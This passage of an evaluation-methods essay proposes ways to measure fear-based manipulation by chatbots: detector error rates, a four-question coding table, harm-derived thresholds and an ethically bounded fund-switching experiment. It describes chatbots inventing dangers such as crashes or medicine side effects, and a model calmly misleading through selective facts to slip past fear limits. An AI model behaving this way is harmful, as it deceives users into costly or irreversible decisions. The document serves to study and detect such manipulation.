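Suppose a health chatbot writes 100,000 replies, of which 5,000 are alarming but honest and 500 are manipulative because they invent or exaggerate dangers. A detector catches 90% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 40% of the alarming but honest ones. It flags 450 manipulative replies and 2,000 honest ones, so only 18% of the flagged replies are manipulative. If checking the facts cuts that 40% to 5%, the detector still catches 450 manipulative replies but wrongly flags only 250 honest ones, so 64% of the flagged replies are manipulative.

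More careful coding would largely solve the problem that honest warnings pose for counting fear tactics, but it wouldn't catch calm deception. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot that led investors to the worse provider talked mostly about fees. A model could stay within any limit on fear tactics and still mislead people by calmly presenting selective facts, and a developer under pressure to reduce fear might train it to do this. Detecting the problem would require measuring what people decide.

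### Four questions for each frightening reply

A better count would record four things about every reply that uses fear. The first is whether the danger is real and described in proportion. A forecast of a crash can't be judged true or false when the chatbot makes it, so the coder should ask whether the stated confidence matches the evidence and whether the reply leaves out facts that would change the user's view of the danger.

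The coder then checks whether the remedy would work, since a useless one can be just as persuasive. For urgency, the coder asks whether anything bad would happen if the user took a day to think. Reversibility depends on the decision, not the wording. A saver who buys a fund can usually sell it, perhaps at a loss, but a patient who stops a medicine may not be able to undo the damage.

The table applies these questions to four replies. A simple count of fear cues would give each of them the same score.

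| Reply | Danger real and in proportion | Remedy works | Urgency real | Can be undone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, call an ambulance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at little cost | Don't count |
| Real crashes, but the fund's own losses left out | Partly | Doubtful | None claimed | Yes, with fees | Count as minor |
| Invented crash, fund closes at midnight | No | No | No | Yes, at a loss | Count as serious |
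| Invented side effect, stop the medicine tonight | No | No | No | Perhaps not | Count as severe |

Two coders who know the facts should agree about the first and last rows. They will disagree more about the second, since almost all advice leaves something out. Evaluators would need to measure and report that disagreement, especially since the automated judge used by Akbulut and colleagues performed poorly on hard cases even without these extra questions.

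With better coding, an evaluator can derive a limit on propensity from a limit on harm. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 50 extra bad switches a year among the million savers. Each exposure to an invented crash adds 0.058 of a switch on average, so the chatbot may invent one in at most 50 / 0.058, or about 860, conversations, which is one in 1,160. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the evaluator needs about 3,500 representative test conversations with no invented crashes.

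A language model can generate and label 3,500 conversations quickly, though simulated savers may not prompt the same tactics as real savers would. The evaluator should also allow for the tactic having a larger effect than average. If d were 0.5, the top of the range predicted for a threat with an easy remedy, the limit would be about one conversation in 2,300.

A calculated limit of this kind seems reasonable for decisions that people can reverse. When a decision's consequences are severe and irreversible, the effect is too hard to measure for the calculation to be very reliable, and evaluators should treat any repeated use of invented dangers as a reason not to release the model. The calculation can still show when small effects add up. A rise in the rate of bad decisions from 1% to about 1.7% hardly counts as a substantial change in behaviour, but it would mean 68,000 more bad decisions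 if ten million people encountered the tactic.

### An experiment to supply the missing number

All of these calculations use an effect size from studies of leaflets and films. An experiment that randomised fear within a chatbot conversation would provide a figure to replace it. The experiment could keep the four randomised replies needed to test the theories (calm or frightening, with or without a remedy) and add a real choice and a delayed measure of regret.

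1. Each participant receives $20, which the experimenters place in one of two funds. The chatbot recommends the other fund, which is steadier but costs $2 more in fees. A fee sheet is one click away.
2. Partway through the conversation, each participant receives one of the four replies, all of which contain only true statements, and rates their fear, annoyance and confidence in the fund.
3. Participants decide whether to switch, and the experimenters move the money accordingly.
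4. To detect avoidance, the experimenters record who closes the chat early, who opens the fee sheet and who accepts a free talk with an independent adviser.
5. A week later, participants receive an account statement showing what each fund charges and how it has performed. They rate how much they regret their decision and can reverse it at no cost.

The offer to reverse a decision measures regret by what people do, which helps because people may tell a questionnaire that they are satisfied to avoid admitting a mistake. Suppose 50 people in 100 switch after the calm reply and 5 of them later switch back, while 63 switch after the frightening reply and 15 switch back. The frightening reply adds 13 switches, but only 3 of them last. Someone who never learns that they chose badly won't regret it, so the experiment also needs an option that is measurably worse.

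Avoidance needs just as much care. A frightened participant who never opens the statement can't reverse the decision, and would look content if the experimenters counted only those who responded. The experimenters should therefore count everyone who received one of the four replies.

Testing whether fear works better with a believable remedy could take 2,600 people if the experiment uses a rating scale, and it takes more if participants make a real choice. If about half of them would switch anyway, the experiment needs roughly 800 people per version, or 3,200 in all. It would need about twice as many if only one in ten would switch anyway. Using a choice that splits people evenly requires fewer participants, but applying the result to rarer decisions assumes that the odds ratio stays the same.

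#### Reporting vulnerable groups separately

An average can hide a group that suffers most of the harm. If nine in ten users become 3 percentage points more likely to choose badly and the other one in ten become 31 points more likely, the average rise is 5.8 points, the same as in the savings example. An evaluator who saw only the average would think the effect was modest for everyone.

A sample of 3,200 would include only about 320 people from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. With half getting a frightening reply and half a calm one, that is too few to detect an effect smaller than a d of about 0.35. The experimenters would need to recruit extra people from such groups. They would also need to name the groups in advance, because if they searched dozens of groups afterwards, some would look vulnerable by chance. Based on Article 5, these could include older people, people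 with disabilities and people in financial difficulty. Anxious users and those attached to a chatbot are worth adding, since fear could plausibly affect them differently.

#### Ethical limits

The groups that most need separate results are also the ones an experiment could most easily hurt. Losing $2 is trivial to most participants, but a frightening conversation about money may distress someone who can't pay the rent. The experimenters should tell participants beforehand that the chatbot may try to persuade them and the conversation may upset them, and should let them stop without losing their payment. An independent monitor should be able to end the trial if people become distressed. At the end, the experimenters should explain the design and pay everyone as if they had chosen the better fund.

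The delay before the final explanation is acceptable only because the replies contain no false statements. An experiment with invented dangers would have to correct them immediately, because leaving people to believe a lie for a week would inflict the harm the threshold is supposed to prevent. Such an experiment could therefore measure regret only after the correction.

No experimenter should frighten patients into stopping real treatment, or have a companion chatbot threaten to abandon a user who depends on it. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

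A company could avoid part of the problem by randomising the removal of fear. If monitoring shows that a deployed assistant already exaggerates dangers, the company could give half of its users a corrected version a few weeks before the rest and compare what the two groups decide. The trial would not make the assistant any more frightening, and the decisions would be real, but the company would have to delay a fix that it already had. A short delay might be defensible for savings questions. If the assistant frightens people out of taking their medicine, the company should correct everyone's version at once, even though it will then never learn the exact size of the effect.
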